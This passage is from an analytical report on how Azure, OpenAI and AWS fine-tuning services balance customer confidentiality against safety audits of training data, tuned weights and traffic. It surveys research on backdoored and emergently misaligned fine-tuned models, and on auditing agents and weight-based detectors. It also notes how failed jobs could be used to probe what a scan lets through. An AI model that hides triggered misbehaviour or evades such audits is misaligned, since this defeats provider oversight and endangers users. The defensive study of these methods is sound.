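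Further training on harmless examples may not fully repair a misaligned model. Wang and colleagues found that 120 examples of secure code were enough to suppress the misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. But when Dubiński and colleagues gave such models up to 10,000 harmless examples, the models could look aligned on standard questions and still misbehave on prompts resembling the original training data. A tester who had seen that data would know which prompts to try.

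### An auditor that gets everything

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested what a provider could detect with both the training data and access to the model. An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was given the training dataset, the base model and the tuned model. It could read examples, question both models, run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, and write code. It then scored the fine-tuning job's risk from 0 to 10.

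The researchers used eight harmful fine-tunes from earlier studies and five harmless ones, all made through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They audited each of the 13 models 20 times with each set of tools, for more than 1,400 audits. With every tool available, the agent detected 56.2% of the harmful fine-tunes while wrongly flagging 1% of the audits of harmless ones.

| What the auditor could use | Harmful jobs detected at 1% false alarms | Needs the training data? |
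|---|---|---|
| Questions to the base and tuned models | 1.4% | No |
| Standard benchmark | 19.4% | No |
| Training data | 23.1% | Yes |
| Data, questions and standard benchmark | 35.6% | Yes |
| Data, questions and a benchmark it could adapt | 47.7% | Yes |
| The same, plus summaries of the whole dataset and a tool for running code | 56.2% | Yes |

If the developer promised that neither people nor software would inspect the training data, the auditor would lose access to the dataset and the summaries. It could still use the base model, which belongs to the developer, and the tuned model unless the promise covered that too. If the developer promised only that no person would review the data, the auditor could still use all of these inputs, because it is a program. But the summarising model had instructions to copy suspicious examples in full, so an employee who read the audit could still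 see customer data.

Egler and colleagues did not test the agent with every tool except the data, so they only partly measured the loss from such a ban. The agent's best result without the data was 19.4%, compared with 56.2% with every tool. On these figures, the ban would lower the result by at most about 37 percentage points. The loss might be smaller, because an agent that could combine the benchmark with questions and code might have beaten 19.4%.

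The dataset was the most useful single input, but it was much more useful when it guided testing. The agent could read a few examples, guess how the tuned model might misbehave, and adapt the benchmark to check. Access to the training data would have helped a tester in the same way with the conditionally misaligned models.

The exact rates are uncertain because each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless jobs, so a 1% false-alarm rate means a single false alarm. With no false alarms allowed, detection with the full set of tools fell from 56.2% to 6.2%, while the version with the adaptable benchmark and no summaries or code tool still caught 45.3%. Repeating the audit helped. When a further agent reviewed ten audits and investigated for itself, it caught 49.4% with no false alarms, using only the data and questions to the models. A single agent with those tools caught 5.6%. Claude Sonnet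 4 dates from 2025, so a newer model might do better.

Cost isn't much of an obstacle to auditing. An audit that examined the data and queried the models took several minutes and cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120.

False alarms are a bigger problem, particularly for confidentiality. Suppose a provider runs 100,000 fine-tuning jobs and one in 1,000 is malicious. At the headline rates, the auditor would flag 56 of the 100 malicious jobs and 999 of the harmless ones, so only about one in 19 flagged jobs would be malicious. Someone would then have to clear the rest, and the easiest way to clear the hospital's job would be to open its file.

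### Examining the weights

The provider holds the tuned weights, so it can examine them even if it has promised not to read the data. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACE, a method that works without the training data and without prompting the model. The auditor first trains reference copies of the base model, some to comply with harmful requests, some to refuse them, and some on ordinary tasks.

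TRACE then uses Δ, the tuned weights minus the base weights. Let C be the average change in the copies trained to comply, and N the midpoint between the average changes in the other two groups. The method finds the non-negative numbers a and b that bring aC + bN closest to Δ. The score is a / (a + b), apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A score near 1 means the customer's training changed the model in much the same way as harmful training would.

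On four open models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the score rose almost in step with the share of harmful training examples. Bao and colleagues also found that harmful models scored higher than harmless ones in 91% to 100% of comparisons on average, depending on the kind of test, where chance would give 50%. Four to eight reference runs of each type, which a provider could easily carry out, were enough to come close to full accuracy.

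These are the best results so far for checking a fine-tune without its data, but the harmful examples were overt enough that a program scanning the training file could also have caught them. Hidden behaviour is harder to detect. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) trained copies of a very small Google model to write code that contacted the wrong web address whenever a secret phrase appeared in the prompt. A language model then read a one-page summary of the weight changes and a short description of the tuning's stated purpose. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models after full fine-tuning, and 7 of 320 clean ones. It flagged none of the 48 backdoored models tuned with LoRA adapters.

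Bulut did much better on adapters by running the model. A script gave the base and tuned models six example tasks and listed the words that tuning had made more likely. With that list, but without the secret phrase, the reviewer flagged 41 of the 48 adapters. A hospital could probably supply a description and six invented patients for a check like this without revealing any real patients.

Other detectors learn from collections of good and bad adapters. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) reports 100% accuracy on test adapters for three small models. But when Bao and colleagues tried PEFTGuard, an older detector of this type, on their own harmful fine-tunes, it did worse than chance. A provider should therefore be cautious about relying on a detector to catch attacks unlike those it was trained on.

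Providers can also compare activations, the values a model computes internally as it processes text. In the mixing experiments by Wang and colleagues, an internal feature associated with toxic characters became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while their behavioural test still found no misalignment. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that comparing activations before and after training can reveal a trait hidden in the number lists. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that recovers such a trait from weight changes, even if the provider doesn't know what to look for. The method needs several datasets from the same teacher, which a provider with one customer's file won't usually have.

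Not reading the training file doesn't fully protect the customer's privacy. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared a model's activations on random web text before and after tuning. Adding the difference to the tuned model's activations as it wrote made it produce text similar in format and general content to the training data. An employee who did this to the hospital's model might well learn that it had trained on discharge letters. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the effect.

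### Watching the model in use

Once the model is deployed, the provider no longer has to guess which prompts bring out bad behaviour. A customer who has trained a model to misbehave on certain prompts has to send those prompts to benefit from it, so the prompts and the answers pass through the provider's machines. The provider would also receive the prompts that bring out accidental misalignment. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, these prompts resembled the training data, and the hospital's daily requests would closely resemble its own training data.

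A real-time classifier can check this traffic, but it can miss misuse in which both the prompt and the answer look innocent. It may also miss a series of requests that are harmless individually but harmful together, which is a major reason for keeping logs. Unless the classifier can block a harmful answer, the answer may reach the user before anyone reacts.

There is much less evidence on how well monitoring works for fine-tuned models than there is for data checks or model tests. Egler and colleagues aimed to stop harmful models before deployment and left monitoring of their use to future work. The case for monitoring therefore rests mainly on the reasoning that hidden behaviour has to appear when someone uses it.

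### What a ban on reading the data would cost

A provider that relied on the training data alone would miss most of the harmful jobs in the auditing study. A ban on reading the data therefore reduces safety less than it may seem to, provided that the provider can still test the tuned model and monitor its use. A customer that also wants to prohibit testing and monitoring is asking the provider to give up much more safety.

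Barring people from reading customer data should weaken detection less than barring programs from reading it, since a program did all the detecting in the study. People would still have to settle some of the false alarms, though the provider could ask the customer for an explanation before anyone opens the data.

A provider can also reduce the danger without looking at the data. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 examples of safe behaviour into their file of 100 harmful ones, the rate of harmful answers fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes a defence that the provider builds into the base model before customers fine-tune it, so that harmful training does less damage.

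Data inspection does catch crude abuse with little effort, before a harmful model exists. Crude abuse matters because it takes little skill, and GPT-4's perfect score on 100 openly harmful examples suggests that an automated scan would stop much of it. A test of the tuned model should catch the same jobs before deployment, but only after the provider has done the training. The test also can't show why the safeguards are gone. A customer who trained on Alpaca and one who trained on requests for malware could both end up with models that fail it, and the quickest way to tell the two customers apart is to read their training files.

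## How does Microsoft Azure exempt customers from human review?

Microsoft exempts approved customers from human review through modified abuse monitoring, but software may still check their prompts and outputs. The exemption covers the use of a model. Fine-tuning has separate automated checks, and Microsoft does not say whether exempt customers must still pass them.

### What happens without an exemption

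By default, every request to an OpenAI model on Azure passes through a real-time filter. Microsoft's standard settings cover hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, protected material such as copyrighted text, and attempts to override the model's instructions. Any customer can adjust how severe content must be before the filter blocks it, but needs Microsoft's approval to turn the filter partly or fully off. That approval is separate from the exemption from human review, so a customer can have one without the other.

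Microsoft also uses the filter's results to look for patterns in a customer's requests. It scores how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether it looks intentional. Repeated attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards, known as jailbreaks, raise the score. A hospital that sends one disturbing note should therefore score lower than a customer that tries 50 versions of the same forbidden request.

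When the monitoring system flags something, an AI model usually reviews a sample first, and the system keeps no copy of what the model reads. An employee reviews the content if the AI review is unavailable or its result is too uncertain.

With a manager's approval, Microsoft employees can open any request that belongs to a potentially abusive pattern, even if the request itself was not flagged. A reviewer could therefore open a patient's unremarkable notes because of what the hospital sent before or after them.

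For models deployed in the European Economic Area (EEA), the reviewers are also in the EEA. Microsoft keeps the review store in the geography the customer chose, even under a "Global" deployment, which lets the model run wherever Microsoft offers it. If a German hospital chose a European geography for a Global deployment, its logs would be stored in Europe, but the model might process its notes on another continent.

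If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer. Unless the abuse is severe or recurring, the customer usually gets a chance to explain or fix it. A customer that does neither may lose access.

Microsoft's current data guide doesn't give a time limit for the review store. In September 2024, the guide still stated that Microsoft stored all prompts and outputs for up to 30 days. Simon (2025) asked on Microsoft's help forum why that sentence had disappeared, and a Microsoft moderator replied that the 30-day limit still applied (*Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*). The current guide also doesn't make clear whether the store holds every prompt or only suspicious ones. Because a forum reply is not a contract term, a hospital that has to justify its storage periods under the GDPR should get both points in writing.

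### What the exemption changes

Microsoft offers modified abuse monitoring to customers who have highly sensitive data or who "don't have the right to permit" storage and human review. Only customers managed by a Microsoft account team or enrolled in an eligible programme can apply, and they must meet further requirements, so a small clinic with highly sensitive data could still fail to qualify.

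In *Enable Zero Data Retention*, Sindham (2026) asked how to turn off logging and human review entirely. A Microsoft moderator answered that the customer must file a support request with a business justification, and typically needs an Enterprise Agreement or a Microsoft Customer Agreement. The moderator used "zero data retention" and "modified abuse monitoring" almost interchangeably, although the exemption leaves several kinds of storage in place.

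| | Default | With modified abuse monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time filter | On | On, unless Microsoft has separately approved a change |
| Automated review for abuse | Yes | May continue while the service processes the content |
| Storage of prompts and outputs for human review | Yes | No |
| Human review | When automated review is not enough | No |
| Storage of training files and tuned models | Until the customer deletes them | The same |

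Microsoft can restrict an exempt customer for "recurring" abuse, so it must keep some record across requests. That record could be a count of flags or a running score, without any text. The data guide doesn't specify what Microsoft keeps or for how long.

Microsoft warns that without human review, detection of potential abuse "may be less accurate". It could miss real abuse, or hurt honest customers by raising more false alarms. Suppose the hospital's psychiatric ward sends hundreds of notes about self-harm, and the AI reviewer is unsure about them. Under the default terms, a Microsoft employee can open a few notes, see that they are medical records and close the case, but the exemption removes that option.

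Instead, the hospital may receive an email about notes that Microsoft hasn't kept. To answer it, the hospital will need its own logs, which the exemption doesn't affect. If automated review keeps finding signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may slow or suspend the hospital's access. It may also ask the hospital to agree to human review again, to reduce the risk of such limits.

Microsoft presents this as a request, and the hospital can refuse. But a hospital whose doctors already depend on the drafting tool would be under pressure to accept, so it should be careful about promising patients that no outsider will ever read their notes. If it did accept, reviewers should only be able to see requests sent from then on, because Microsoft would not have stored earlier ones for review.

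### Checking that the exemption is on

An approved customer can check that logging is off by opening the overview page of its resource (the instance of the service it has set up) in the Azure portal, clicking on the JSON view, and looking in the list of capabilities for "ContentLogging" with the value "false". Azure's command-line tool can show the same entry. The entry doesn't appear if logging is on, so a lawyer who searches for "ContentLogging: true" will find nothing and might wrongly conclude that logging is off.

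It is worth checking every resource, because the sources disagree about what Microsoft approves. Microsoft's guide and the moderator who answered Simon both refer to an approved subscription, which is an account that can contain many resources. But the moderator who answered Sindham wrote that Microsoft grants approval for each resource separately. If that is right, a team that sets up a new resource for its tuned model could lose the exemption without noticing.

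The value only shows that Microsoft has turned off data storage for abuse monitoring. It doesn't cover files that the customer uploads or the message history that some optional features keep. One of these, stored completions, saves a deployed model's inputs and outputs so the customer can later use them for fine-tuning. An exempt hospital that turned it on would again be storing its patients' notes on Microsoft's machines, although in the hospital's own section of the cloud.

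The value also comes from Microsoft. It is good evidence of which setting applies to the account, but it can't prove to an outsider what the machines do with a prompt.

Microsoft's terms for previews, which are features offered before their full release, let authorised employees review data that has triggered its automated systems, unless the product's documentation or terms provide otherwise. Several fine-tuning options are previews. One is the cheap "Developer" training tier, which uses idle machines and, according to Microsoft, doesn't guarantee where the data goes. Another is interactive training, which gives customers control of lower-level training operations and was still in preview in October, according to Microsoft's *AI on Azure* (2026). An exemption that a customer obtained for a finished product may not extend to these previews.

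### Two automatic checks on a fine-tuning job

The scan of the training file and the test of the tuned model both check for only four kinds of harm: violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. Microsoft runs these checks in private workspaces dedicated to the customer and keeps only the final result, "deployable" or "not deployable".

Customers can't change the thresholds for these checks, and their own filter settings don't affect them. Even if Microsoft let the hospital relax the self-harm filter for everyday use, a file of psychiatric letters could still fail the check before training.

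None of the four categories covers malware or fraud, so a customer could probably train a model on requests for malicious code without failing the data check. None is specific to biological or chemical weapons either, though the violence category might catch some of that material. The hospital has most reason to worry about patients' names appearing in the tuned model's answers, and the checks don't look for them.

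Microsoft already has broader tests than its fine-tuning check. For its public model rankings, it tests models' knowledge of cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical security. It also offers customers evaluations of how easily a system can be jailbroken and whether it reproduces protected material. A jailbreak or malware test would probably add more to the fine-tuning check than a knowledge test, because a short fine-tune is more likely to change which requests a model refuses than to change its knowledge.

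The data check would probably pass the 6,000 examples of insecure code that made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, because the code contains no violence or hate. The second check is designed to find answers like the tuned model's praise for Nazis. But the model misbehaved only about 6% of the time on the pre-registered questions, and Microsoft blocks a model only if its harmful answers exceed an "acceptable rate", which Microsoft doesn't quantify in its description of the check.

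### Do the checks still apply to today's models?

Microsoft describes the checks in an older preview document that names GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4. There is newer evidence that Microsoft still tests the tuned model. Under its December 2025 instructions, a customer who pauses a job gets a deployable checkpoint only "once safety evaluations are complete", and the data guide, which Microsoft revised in October 2025, still describes the test. The only evidence for the scan of training data is the preview document and a 2024 announcement, so a customer can be less sure that the scan still works as described.

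The available models have changed since then. In May 2026, Microsoft listed GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and three sizes of GPT-4.1 for ordinary fine-tuning on pairs of inputs and outputs. It also listed o4-mini, a reasoning model, for reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the model writes its own answers during training and a grader set up by the customer rewards the better ones. A scan of the training file is less likely to detect a harmful aim in this case, because the aim could be in the grader instead of the examples. Microsoft's preview document doesn't mention reinforcement fine-tuning.

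GPT-5's release status is less clear. *Customize a model with fine-tuning* lists it as a private preview, but Microsoft announced in May 2026 that reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 had become generally available with restricted access. Microsoft offers it by invitation only. An invited customer has reason to ask which description is right, because the answer could determine whether the preview terms on human review apply.

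Customers can also tune open-weight models on Azure, including Qwen3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. For models that customers deploy from the general catalogue, Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* describes real-time screening if the customer has content filtering enabled, but mentions neither a review store nor human reviewers. The hospital might therefore get much of what it wants by tuning one of these models, without applying for an exemption. It should first confirm which terms cover the model, since Microsoft sells some models by other developers under the same monitoring rules as OpenAI's.

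### Must an exempt customer pass both checks?

Microsoft's documents don't answer this question. They describe the exemption without mentioning the fine-tuning checks, and the checks without mentioning the exemption.

Exempt customers probably still have to pass both fine-tuning checks. The exemption ends human review and the storage that supports it, but the checks involve neither, since software runs them and Microsoft keeps only the verdict. Microsoft also describes the checks as part of providing fine-tuning, and customers cannot alter them through their filter settings. If so, Microsoft will reject a file of violent material from an exempt customer as it would from any other customer.

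Microsoft describes human review only for prompts and outputs, and mentions no routine in which employees read training files. But the exemption doesn't guarantee that they never will. The hospital's 20,000 letters are the most sensitive data it gives Microsoft, so it should ask Microsoft to state in writing who may open the training file, for example when a job fails and the hospital asks for help.

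### Disputing a verdict

If the letters fail the first check, the hospital learns only which harm categories caused the failure. Microsoft's sample message doesn't identify the offending examples or show how far over the limit they were, so it is little help in finding the problem among 20,000 letters.

Microsoft lets customers run its safety evaluators on their own data, so the hospital can investigate by itself. The evaluators report a defect rate, which is the percentage of responses with undesired content. The results could help the hospital find the letters that caused the problem, but it can't use them to overturn the decision because it doesn't know the thresholds Microsoft applied.

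The hospital could also submit half the letters at a time. If a single letter causes the failure, ten rounds of halving would narrow 20,000 letters down to about 20. Microsoft doesn't charge for jobs that fail the checks, but the hospital would need to cancel the halves that pass to limit training costs. An attacker could use the same free failures to learn what passes the scan.

A failure at the second check is harder to dispute. The hospital can't deploy the rejected model, so it can't query it to find out what went wrong. The model may not be the cause. In the OpenAI forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a dataset that had once passed began to fail, and a reply explained that OpenAI had released an update to prevent the problem. That happened on OpenAI's own service, but an Azure customer given only a pass-or-fail result would struggle to tell whether the test or the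 model was at fault.

Keeping only the verdict also makes it hard for Microsoft to improve its checks. Without the simulated conversations, its engineers can't check whether a rejected model was really dangerous, or whether a model that later caused harm had nearly failed the test. They could rerun the test on a tuned model that the customer hasn't deleted, but Microsoft doesn't describe doing so.

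Microsoft could keep more detail about the test without keeping any patient data. A score for each category, the number of conversations and the version of the test would show whether a model failed narrowly or badly, and whether failures rose sharply after an update. These records would reveal very little about any letter, so the hospital would have little reason to object and could use them in an appeal.

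### How the terms have changed

Microsoft announced both fine-tuning checks on May 21, 2024, along with the public preview of GPT-4 fine-tuning. In *Announcing Fine Tuning for GPT-4, AI Studio Support, and API improvements*, AliciaFrame (2024) explained that Microsoft introduced the checks because customers were worried about removing a model's safeguards by accident and because Microsoft wanted to stop people from removing them on purpose. In September 2024, Microsoft updated its data guide to describe how these safety evaluations handle data.

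On November 18, 2024, Microsoft updated the guide to cover a new practice, the review of prompts and outputs by AI models. This probably means that employees read less of most customers' material, but an AI model may also read exempt customers' material, which employees are not allowed to see. A company that obtained its exemption before that date and told its clients that nobody reviews their data should check whether that is still accurate.

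On October 3, 2025, Microsoft extended the guide from OpenAI's models to all "Azure Direct Models", which it hosts and sells under its own terms. The company also clarified how it deals with severe or recurring abuse.

The most recent change affects who can get the exemption. In July 2025, Microsoft's page on abuse monitoring did not distinguish between models. By April 2026, Microsoft had added that some advanced models "may have more stringent criteria for turning off abuse monitoring", without naming the models or the criteria.

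Microsoft has also restricted access to some models. In September 2026, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra through a Limited Access Program (Sweetman and Moneypenny, 2026). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has been generally available since November 17 (Microsoft, 2026), but permission to use a model doesn't include permission to turn off its monitoring. A hospital that replaces its tuned GPT-4.1 with an untuned GPT-6.2 Astra can't assume that its exemption will carry over.

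## How do OpenAI's retention controls apply to fine-tuning?

OpenAI's two exemptions keep a customer's prompts and the model's answers out of its abuse-monitoring logs. Neither exemption removes the training file or the records of a tuning job, which stay on OpenAI's servers until the customer deletes them. OpenAI is also closing its fine-tuning service, and in January 2027 it will shut down the main models that customers have tuned.

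### Logs and stored files

OpenAI divides the data it stores for API customers into abuse-monitoring logs and application state. The logs help it enforce its usage policies and may contain prompts, answers, and information derived from them, such as classifier scores. Application state is the data a feature must keep to work, which for fine-tuning includes the uploaded examples.

By default, OpenAI creates logs for every API feature and keeps them for up to 30 days. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or if doing so is "reasonably necessary" to protect its services or a third party from harm. A hospital, for example, therefore shouldn't promise patients that all their data will be deleted after 30 days.

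The rules for application state depend on the endpoint, the address that receives a particular kind of request. For both fine-tuning jobs and uploaded files, OpenAI lists abuse-monitoring logs kept for up to 30 days and application state kept "until deleted", and marks the endpoint as not eligible for ZDR. A customer without an exemption may therefore have training material in both the logs and application state, and some of it could remain in the logs after the customer deletes the file.

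### What the two exemptions change

Modified abuse monitoring keeps customer content out of the abuse-monitoring logs for every endpoint. Zero data retention (ZDR) does the same, and also stops OpenAI from saving answers as application state on Responses and Chat Completions, its two main endpoints for using a model, even if the customer's software asks it to. Both controls have an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse.

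| | Default | Modified abuse monitoring | ZDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers in abuse-monitoring logs | Normally up to 30 days | No | No |
| Answers saved by the Responses endpoint | 30 days or more, unless the customer turns storage off | Same as default | No |
| Training file | Until deleted | Until deleted | Until deleted |
| Records of the tuning job | Until deleted | Until deleted | Until deleted |

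A ZDR customer can still fine-tune, but OpenAI says that endpoints ineligible for ZDR may store application state even when the customer has ZDR switched on. Its healthcare terms work the same way. OpenAI's *HIPAA-Eligible Endpoints* requires one of the two exemptions for sending patient data, then lists files and fine-tuning jobs among the permitted endpoints "even if data is retained". A newer help page, OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality*, still lists both endpoints but calls the required exemption "Modified Retention". An American hospital would therefore need an exemption before uploading its 20,000 letters, and OpenAI would still store them.

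Zero data retention (ZDR) protects the training file no more than modified abuse monitoring does, although a customer could easily assume otherwise from the name.

OpenAI has to approve a customer for either exemption, and the customer must accept additional requirements. The company doesn't publish its approval criteria and refers applicants to its sales team. Once approved, an organisation can choose one exemption for all its projects, set each project separately, or switch the controls off for a single project. The hospital should check the setting for the project that its letter-drafting software uses, because the organisation-wide setting may not apply to it.

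European customers also need an approved retention control and a signed contract amendment before OpenAI will store their content in Europe. Fine-tuning of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions is among the services that support regional storage.

Customers who enable either exemption become "responsible for ensuring their users abide by OpenAI's policies for safe and responsible use". The hospital's users are its own doctors, so it could meet this duty by keeping its own logs and looking into odd requests. A company that puts a tuned model behind a public chatbot has a much harder task because its users are strangers. OpenAI doesn't explain in this clause how a customer should monitor its users. The clause also does little to prevent harm if the customer itself misuses the model.

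### When OpenAI withdraws an exemption

Under Safety Retention, OpenAI may withdraw a customer's exemption for particular models if this is "reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk activity". It must notify the customer in writing first. OpenAI may then store content that its classifiers flag, and its reviewers may read that content. Unflagged content stays under the customer's earlier terms, so OpenAI keeps less than it would by default.

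OpenAI can impose Safety Retention only if it has a concern about severe risk. After that, a person may read any content flagged for a potential breach of OpenAI's usage policies or the customer's agreement. If the hospital were moved to this tier, a reviewer might read psychiatric notes that a classifier had flagged for self-harm, even if the original concern was unrelated to them.

The advance notice gives an honest customer time to stop sending sensitive material, but a malicious customer can use that time to leave. OpenAI can't read the malicious customer's earlier prompts, because it never logged them, but it may still have the training file.

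OpenAI doesn't specify in its retention rules whether investigators may open that file. *OpenAI Enterprise Privacy*, from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, reports that OpenAI limits access to stored API data to specialised outside contractors and authorised employees who need it for their work. Some people can therefore still read a training file.

OpenAI also marks fine-tuning as ineligible for Safety Retention. It explains what "ineligible" means for ZDR but not for Safety Retention, so a customer that receives a notice should ask whether it can still start tuning jobs. OpenAI applies the same label to one form of Private Safety Processing, a newer system in which software does the monitoring.

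### What a tuning job leaves behind

Suppose the hospital had tuned GPT-4.1 directly through OpenAI. The job would leave the training file and a results file, plus a validation file if the hospital had set aside examples to measure progress. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* also describes a job record, which lists the base model, the settings and the number of tokens used in training. The record contains little that could identify a patient. The tuned model and its last three checkpoints, which OpenAI saves, are more sensitive because they may have memorised parts of the letters.

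OpenAI lets customers set an expiry time of one hour to 30 days when they upload a file. If they don't set one, OpenAI keeps a fine-tuning file until somebody deletes it. The hospital should probably set an expiry time, because otherwise complying with the GDPR's limit on storage would depend on an employee remembering to delete the file. The countdown starts at upload, so the hospital has to allow enough time for safety screening, training, and perhaps a second attempt.

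Deleting the training file doesn't delete the tuned model, so the hospital would have to delete the model and its checkpoints separately once it no longer needed them. ConductAtlas' *Fine-Tuning Data Ownership and Retention* quotes OpenAI's promise, on its privacy page, that tuned models are for the customer's use alone.

Reinforcement fine-tuning stores additional data. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains that each job automatically creates an evaluation, which records the validation prompts, the model's answers and the grader's output during training. OpenAI keeps evaluation data until the customer deletes it, and the evaluations endpoint isn't eligible for ZDR either. A customer that deleted only its training and validation files could therefore leave copies of some prompts in the evaluation. OpenAI gave November 30, 2026 as the shutdown date for its evaluations product, so a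 customer with old records there should ask what has happened to them.

A customer-managed key gives some customers more control over stored files. OpenAI creates a data key to encrypt the file, and the customer's key service encrypts that data key with a master key that never leaves the service. OpenAI stores the encrypted data key with the file and needs the customer's key service to decrypt it each time OpenAI opens the file. If the customer withdraws permission, OpenAI can no longer read the file.

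This protects the letters between training runs, but the hospital has to grant access for training. OpenAI excludes image fine-tuning from the feature, but not ordinary text fine-tuning. It says the keys cover application state but doesn't say whether they also cover tuned weights. The hospital should ask, because encrypting only the file would leave any text memorised in the weights unprotected by the key.

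### Storage when the tuned model is in use

Customers call a tuned model through Responses or Chat Completions, as they would an untuned one. The retention rules for those endpoints should therefore apply, although OpenAI doesn't say so explicitly for tuned models. If those rules do apply, a hospital with zero data retention (ZDR) would have better protection for its daily prompts than for the letters it used for training.

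A hospital with modified abuse monitoring would need to turn storage off in every request to the Responses endpoint. The endpoint saves answers for at least 30 days by default, and modified abuse monitoring doesn't prevent this because the saved answers count as application state. If the hospital's programmers forgot to turn storage off, OpenAI would be storing drafts about current patients, even though its abuse-monitoring logs contained none of them.

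ZDR also allows some storage. OpenAI may keep encrypted intermediate values computed from a prompt for up to 24 hours so that it can process similar prompts faster. These values stay on the machine that ran the model. This exception is minor for most customers, but it matters to a lawyer who has promised a client that nothing is ever stored.

Software can still check an exempt customer's requests. In August 2026, OpenAI said its existing ZDR-compatible safety systems judged each interaction individually. They could block an openly dangerous request to a tuned model, but they don't monitor across requests.

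### Checks on the file and the model

OpenAI has checked training data since it launched fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023. It said in *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates* that it would pass every training file through its moderation tool and a second system powered by GPT-4. Later that year, Qi and colleagues still got 100 harmful examples through these checks.

By August 2024, OpenAI was also "continuously" running automated safety evaluations on tuned models and monitoring their use, according to its *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024). OpenAI can write a new test and run it on an old tuned model without reading any of the customer's prompts, which helps keep customer data confidential.

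According to the current instructions, which are undated, an automated system screens the training file when the customer starts a job, so a file can be uploaded and stored without being screened. After a file passes, the customer can reuse it without waiting. This gives the hospital a small incentive to leave its letters on OpenAI's machines, since a new upload would probably have to be screened again.

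After training, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, according to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, and blocks deployment if too many answers in any category fail. The categories include the four in Microsoft's check, as well as instructions for illegal acts, praise for certain ideologies, and "sensitive" data that violates OpenAI's policies. A model tuned to write malware is probably less likely to pass OpenAI's test than Microsoft's. OpenAI doesn't explain what counts as sensitive data, so the hospital can't assume the test would catch a patient's name.

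Customers can see which categories failed, but OpenAI doesn't publish the thresholds, and it describes the data screening in even less detail. In the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, one customer objected that a dataset was blocked a month after they had prepared it. Because the service is closing, a customer who gets an unexplained rejection may not have another chance to train.

As at Microsoft, an exemption probably doesn't remove these checks. OpenAI requires training data to pass the screening "for product safety reasons" and lists no exception for exempt customers.

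### The end of self-serve fine-tuning

OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service to new customers on May 7, 2026, and later to organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the 60 days before July 2. The remaining customers can create fine-tuning jobs until January 6, 2027.

Tuned models stop working when OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI hadn't set a retirement date for GPT-4.1 when it announced the closure. On October 14, 2026, it set the date for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions as January 14, 2027. A GPT-4.1 model tuned in the first days of January will therefore be usable for little more than a week. OpenAI gave three months' notice of the retirements, but under its policy it normally gives at least six for generally available models.

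OpenAI explained the shutdown in an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). The company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than their predecessors, that prompting had become cheaper and faster, and that it was seeing fewer uses that needed fine-tuning. Some customers had other theories. One guessed, in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, that OpenAI was short of computing power.

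OpenAI's timeline gives no date for deleting old training files. Under the company's usual rule, the hospital's letters would stay in storage after the model trained on them stops working. Any customer leaving the service should delete its files, checkpoints and tuned models itself while it still has easy access to them.

### What a customer can do instead

OpenAI recommends replacing the retired models with GPT-6 Luna, a newer model that it doesn't offer for fine-tuning. The hospital could instead put detailed instructions and two or three invented sample letters in each prompt. This would expose much less patient data than fine-tuning, because there would be no file of 20,000 letters and no tuned weights that might memorise them. The hospital would still send the current patient's notes to OpenAI with every request. It would also have to test whether the drafts were as good, since OpenAI's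 general claim about newer models may not hold for German discharge letters.

A customer that needs its existing model after the shutdown date can ask OpenAI's sales team about dedicated capacity, meaning machines reserved for one customer. OpenAI offers this "in some cases" but doesn't say whether that includes fine-tuned versions.

OpenAI has also offered large customers the chance to build custom models with its AI experts and researchers. An interested company would need to ask whether the programme is still open and who would handle its data. The programme could easily be a poor fit for a customer whose main concern is confidentiality, because OpenAI's staff might need to look at the examples to help design the training.

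Fine-tuning through Azure is the closest substitute. Microsoft still offers it in Foundry, though it has limited further training on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to current customers. The hospital couldn't move its tuned GPT-4.1 to Azure, because OpenAI keeps the weights. It would have to upload the letters to Microsoft, pass Microsoft's checks and train again. It would also need a new exemption from Microsoft, because OpenAI's approval doesn't carry over, even though both companies call the exemption modified abuse monitoring.

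## How do Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud limit who sees customer data?

Amazon Bedrock keeps customer data away from the model's developer and, for most models, stores no prompts for abuse monitoring. Google Cloud may log suspicious prompts and let its employees read them, but customers who have signed a separate contract called a Master Agreement are exempt by default. Amazon and Google publish less than Microsoft or OpenAI about how they check fine-tuning jobs.

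### How a tuning job runs on Bedrock

AWS keeps one account per model developer in each region, and the developer can't enter it. After a developer delivers its model, AWS copies the software for running and training the model into one of these accounts. Anthropic could therefore supply the program that trains a Claude model on a hospital's letters without being able to watch it run.

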